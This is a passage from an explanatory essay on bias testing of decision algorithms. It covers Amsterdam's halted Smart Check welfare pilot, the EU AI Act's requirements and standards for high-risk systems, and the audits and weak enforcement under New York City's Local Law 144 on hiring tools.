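The safeguards arguably worked, since the city published what it was doing, measured the bias, and stopped after a few months instead of six years. It had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The projected savings, if realistic, would have covered that within three months, so the investment wasn't absurd.

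This reading is weak because the city had no usable pass mark. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink stopped the project because it couldn't meet the condition of preventing unintended discrimination "with certainty". No pilot of any size could show that. A maximum acceptable gap for each group, and a sample large enough to measure it, would have given the developers a test they could pass or fail. Without these, the outcome depended on what a politician felt able to defend.

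The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare clients and representatives, called for an end to the project in March 2022, before the first bias results. It objected to the lack of democratic control and to the use of age as a risk factor, which the city then dropped. It also argued that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate. Caseworkers already screen every application, which weakens this last argument. But the city still needed to show that the model would do the job better, and the pilot didn't show that convincingly.

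De Zwart made much the same case to the city council in November 2023 and asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Better procedures might not have won over the people affected either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients' views, in which offering them a right of appeal increased their trust in such systems only slightly.

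Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that stopping it was also a choice. The city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council didn't dispute this, and said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory. The city had good reason not to use Smart Check after the pilot, and its benchmark was an equally good reason to change how caseworkers screen applications.

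### Developments since the pilot

The city has done less about the second problem. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times. City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter from 2024, lists existing precautions, such as having a second person check every decision and offering staff a course on working without prejudice. The second check applies to the final decision, so it does little for someone who has already been investigated needlessly.

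Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who worked on Smart Check, has ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. But Amsterdam has used an algorithm since July 2025 to select the requests for municipal tax relief that qualify, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry. A person makes the final decision. This is closer to de Zwart's suggestion, although it only helps people who have already applied.

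Another scandal followed at the national level, where the student finance agency, DUO, had used a risk profile to choose which students to check for falsely claiming the higher grant for living away from their parents. Students with a migration background came under suspicion disproportionately often, although the profile didn't use ethnicity. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) calls it "a new Dutch scandal", and in November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

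The non-profit Algorithm Audit analysed DUO's process using data on migration background from the national statistics office. It examined the risk profile, the manual selection after it, how far staff followed the algorithm's prediction, and the students' later objections. Measuring each step separately makes it possible to tell whether staff reduced or added to the algorithm's bias, which is unclear in Amsterdam's pilot.

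A national algorithm framework has collected practical advice for Dutch officials since 2024, and experts have been drafting a technical agreement on how to test profiling algorithms for discrimination. Still, *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far the numerical tests overlap with the legal one. A court would ask whether a difference in treatment is justified, and an equal false positive share across groups doesn't answer that question.

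Unlike Amsterdam, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions kept its model in use after finding disparities, partly because a person makes the final decision on each payment. The department uses the model to pick out possible fraud among people who request an advance on Universal Credit, the main British welfare payment. An internal fairness analysis from February 2024, released later that year after a freedom of information request, found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not analysed race or sex.

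Amsterdam also left the final decision to a human, but it stopped anyway, on evidence that was probably weaker. The two acted differently mostly because they counted different things as harm. A human decision at the end can prevent a wrongful refusal, but Amsterdam had set out to limit needless investigations, and the applicant has already been through one by the time a human decides.

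## The EU AI Act and New York's hiring law: making the tests compulsory

No AI law required Amsterdam to test Smart Check for bias, so the city chose its own measure of fairness and had no pass mark to meet. New York City has enforced a compulsory bias test for some hiring software since July 2023, and the European Union will require much broader testing of many narrow models from December 2027. Neither law sets a pass mark. The rules under New York's Local Law 144 prescribe a single statistic, the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, while the EU's AI Act gives developers general duties on accuracy, robustness, security and bias and lets them choose how to measure each one.

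### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The Act, in force since August 2024, places its main testing duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess, as is the case for many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, welfare decisions, biometrics or law enforcement. The European Commission's online overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. An ordinary spam filter fits neither description, so the Act doesn't require its developer to test it against attackers.

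Some systems with a listed use are exempt because they pose no significant risk. A program that only converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring job applicants on their likely performance is profiling. A provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) that claims the exemption has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

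### What Articles 9, 10 and 15 require

Article 9 requires risk management for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, which Amsterdam's pilot would have struggled to do.

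Article 10 covers the data used to train and test a model. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people and places the model is meant for, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The provider must look for biases in the data that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent or correct them. A difference in the model's outputs between groups, such as a higher error rate for women, falls mainly under Article 9, as a risk to fundamental rights.

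Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system has to cope with errors and faults, and the provider has to protect it against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks that extract confidential information. The instructions for use must also include the model's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

Checking for bias often takes data that European privacy law restricts, such as people's ethnicity or health. The Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other models. They may use the data only if nothing else, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They must delete it once they have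 corrected the bias, and they can't give other parties access to it. Read literally, this last condition could stop a provider from arranging an audit like New York's, in which an outside auditor receives the data.

### A hiring model's conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Suppose a company has built a model that scores applicants for warehouse jobs from 0 to 100, based on their CVs. Employers will interview everyone who scores above 70. The company's work would go roughly like this:

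1. It classifies the model. Recruitment is on the Annex III list and the model profiles people, so it is high-risk.
2. It lists what could go wrong. The model might reject qualified women because most of the past employees in its training data were men, or an employer might use it to hire managers. The company then sets its limits. It decides that the model must select at least 80% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters consider qualified, and that this share may differ by at most five percentage points between men and women.
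3. It checks whether the CVs in its data come from the countries where it plans to sell the model, and whether the "good hire" label just reflects the preferences of past managers.
4. It tests the model on CVs with spelling mistakes, odd layouts and foreign qualifications. Applicants may also try to fool the model by hiding keywords in white text, so the company tests for that too.
5. It checks its technical documentation and quality-management system against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the model.
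6. It monitors the model after sale and repeats the assessment if it makes a substantial change.

Nobody outside the company has to examine the model before it goes on sale. The rules are stricter for some other systems:

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Role of harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring model | The provider | Helpful but not necessary |
| Remote face identification | The provider or an independent "notified body" | The provider may assess itself only if it follows standards, or equivalent EU specifications, for all the requirements |
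| AI in a product under listed safety laws | Whoever the product law requires | Where that law allows self-assessment based on standards, the maker must also follow standards or specifications for all the AI requirements |

The weakness of self-assessment is that the company sets the limits and also decides whether the model meets them. If an early trial showed a gap of eight points between men and women, the company could set the limit at ten before the official test. The law doesn't specify a maximum gap, so an authority that later objected would have to argue that ten points isn't appropriate. It could demand the documentation and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

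### Standards in place of numbers

The EU expects harmonised standards to supply the missing detail. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write them. Two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI in 2021. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow a cited standard get a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat them as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. Other providers can comply too, but have to show it in their own way.

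The standards are late. The Commission first requested them in 2023 and replaced that request in 2025 to match the final Act. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the first citation for quality management, a reference to EN 18286, in October 2026. A quality-management standard covers how a company organises its design work, testing and record-keeping. The warehouse model's developer could follow it fully and still not know how accurate or fair the model has to be.

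Separate standards cover accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, and bias. In a reply to an inquiry that began in September 2025, the European Commission described the AI Act's standards as still in development. They give no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites them. A system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, now also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration under that law covers them.

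Even a finished standard may not set numerical limits. ISO/IEC 25059, for example, lets companies choose their own metrics and thresholds. A bias standard like this would make providers more consistent in what they document, but they could still disagree about how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

The delay was one of the main reasons for July's amendment, which postponed the duties for Annex III uses, including hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

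A provider that sells the first unit of a hiring model before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a change in design. It probably should in some cases, because D'Amour and colleagues found that even changing the random seed could alter a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. If retraining doesn't count, a vendor could replace the model's weights every few months and still rely on the date of the first sale.

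### Who should decide what counts as bias

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the standards were being written. It argued that the public should know who writes harmonised standards because they are part of EU law, citing a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The committee doesn't publish its experts' affiliations or its meeting minutes. The group also said that a few large companies dominate the work, and it wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

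The Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus, and that it cannot interfere in the technical content. But it supervises the process. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts. The European Parliament and national governments can also object to a standard after it is cited.

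The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission does review the standards' substance and is working to involve more civil society groups. But she asked it to press the standards bodies to be more open, and suggested several ways to do so.

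Openness would help, but part of the dispute is whether a technical committee should settle questions of rights at all. A standard could require equal selection rates, equal error rates or calibration, and the COMPAS case showed that a model generally can't satisfy all three when groups have different base rates. Choosing between them means deciding who should bear the harm from mistakes. Engineers can explain the consequences of each choice, but they have no special authority to make it. The Commission's review doesn't fully solve this problem, because the Commission checks a standard against the Act, which doesn't choose a measure either.

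The alternatives to having a committee choose the measure aren't obviously better. A parliament would struggle to write a suitable measure for every use, from exam scoring to face recognition, and keep it up to date. If a standard left the choice open, each provider would make it privately. I think the committee should at least have to publish which measures it considered and why it chose the one it did, which it could do without opening every meeting to the public.

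### New York's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. A city department chose the measure used in the test. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law places no such duties on the company that made the tool.

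The law itself only requires the audit to assess the tool's "disparate impact" (a disproportionate effect on some groups) by sex, race and ethnicity. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set the calculation in its rules. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants who move forward, and then

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

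If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 20% and 12%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6. For tools that only give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

Under the long-standing four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a ratio of 0.6 doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination.

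Local Law 144 doesn't adopt even this guideline. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no specific action in response to an audit. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Local Law 144 would allow an employer to publish that figure and keep using the tool, though the employer could still be liable under discrimination law.

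### What the ratio cannot show

The impact ratio is a version of demographic parity, so it takes no account of whether the tool selects the right people. Suppose a tool produces these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 300 |
| Selected | 200 | 200 |
| Selected and qualified | 200 | 50 |

The impact ratio is 1.0, but a qualified man has a 67% chance of selection and a qualified woman 17%. A tool that picked names at random would also get about 1.0. A low ratio can come from real differences in qualifications, so it warrants investigation but does not prove bias.

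For scoring tools, comparing groups at the median can miss a disparity at the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose men's and women's scores both average 50 and follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 for men and 8 for women. Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. If an employer interviews only people who score above 70, it will interview 2.3% of the men and 0.6% of the women, a ratio of 0.27.

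The ratio is unstable for small groups. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may skip the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must justify this, and the published summary must still include the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. Even with 100 applicants of each sex, selection rates of 12% and 20% give a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.31 to 1.16, which includes both severe disadvantage and none.

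Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the city doesn't let auditors infer it. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated the most extreme possibilities. If a tool selected s of the a applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

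s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x).

In the same example from the city, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. Another 250 people had no recorded race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected.

### What employers published

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

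The other 373 may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools. The city's rules also cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight needs no audit, and employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption.

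Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits, in 44 reports published by early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with an earlier result from Wright and colleagues, who found that 96% of the individual ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. An audit like the city's first example has 20 ratios, besides the three that are 1 by definition. If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of such audits would have at least one below 0.8.

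The quality of the audits was poor. Some of the main problems were:

- 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Under the most extreme assumption about who these people were, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure falls to 28%.
- 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the result had nothing to do with the tool.
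- Employers can share an audit based on pooled data. A reader often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that published the audit.
- 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition.

The published audits may also make the tools in general use seem fairer than they are. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while an employer that publishes nothing risks only a fine if the city finds out. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use is a separate violation, so a year without an audit could cost at most about $546,500. A large employer might well prefer that risk to a discrimination case.

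### The Comptroller's audit and the city's reply

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of the hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints but received few. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer.

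The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to DLA Piper, the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better training, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and more help from the technology office. But it declined to study why it gets so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all of the Comptroller's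 17 cases.

This reply is hard to accept, because a department that waits for complaints, and whose hotline loses most of them, would see little evidence of violations however common they were. DLA Piper expected stricter enforcement after the review, as did Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, but they based this on the city's promises. Both firms also have an interest in employers taking the law seriously. DLA Piper advises companies on compliance, and DCI produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

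### The same model under both laws

Suppose the warehouse model selects 20% of men and 12% of women, and its developer sells it in both the EU and New York. In New York, an employer that relies mainly on the score has to publish the ratio of the two rates, 0.6. It doesn't have to find out why the rates differ, and nobody has to test the model on unusual CVs or hidden keywords.

In the EU, the developer would have to do both from December 2027. It might discover that the model penalises gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have had children, and retrain it. Or it might conclude that the difference in selection rates reflects relevant experience and leave the model unchanged. The Act doesn't require it to publish those rates, so applicants would probably never learn about the difference.

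Testing under the EU's rules should find more faults if providers test honestly, because it covers causes and conditions that a single ratio leaves out. New York's law lets outsiders check the results, because employers must publish them. Gerchick and colleagues could not otherwise have identified the random test data and the impossible ratios, and a European researcher would have no right to see the equivalent documents. An applicant who suspects discrimination would also find it easier to start a case in New York if the employer had published its audit.
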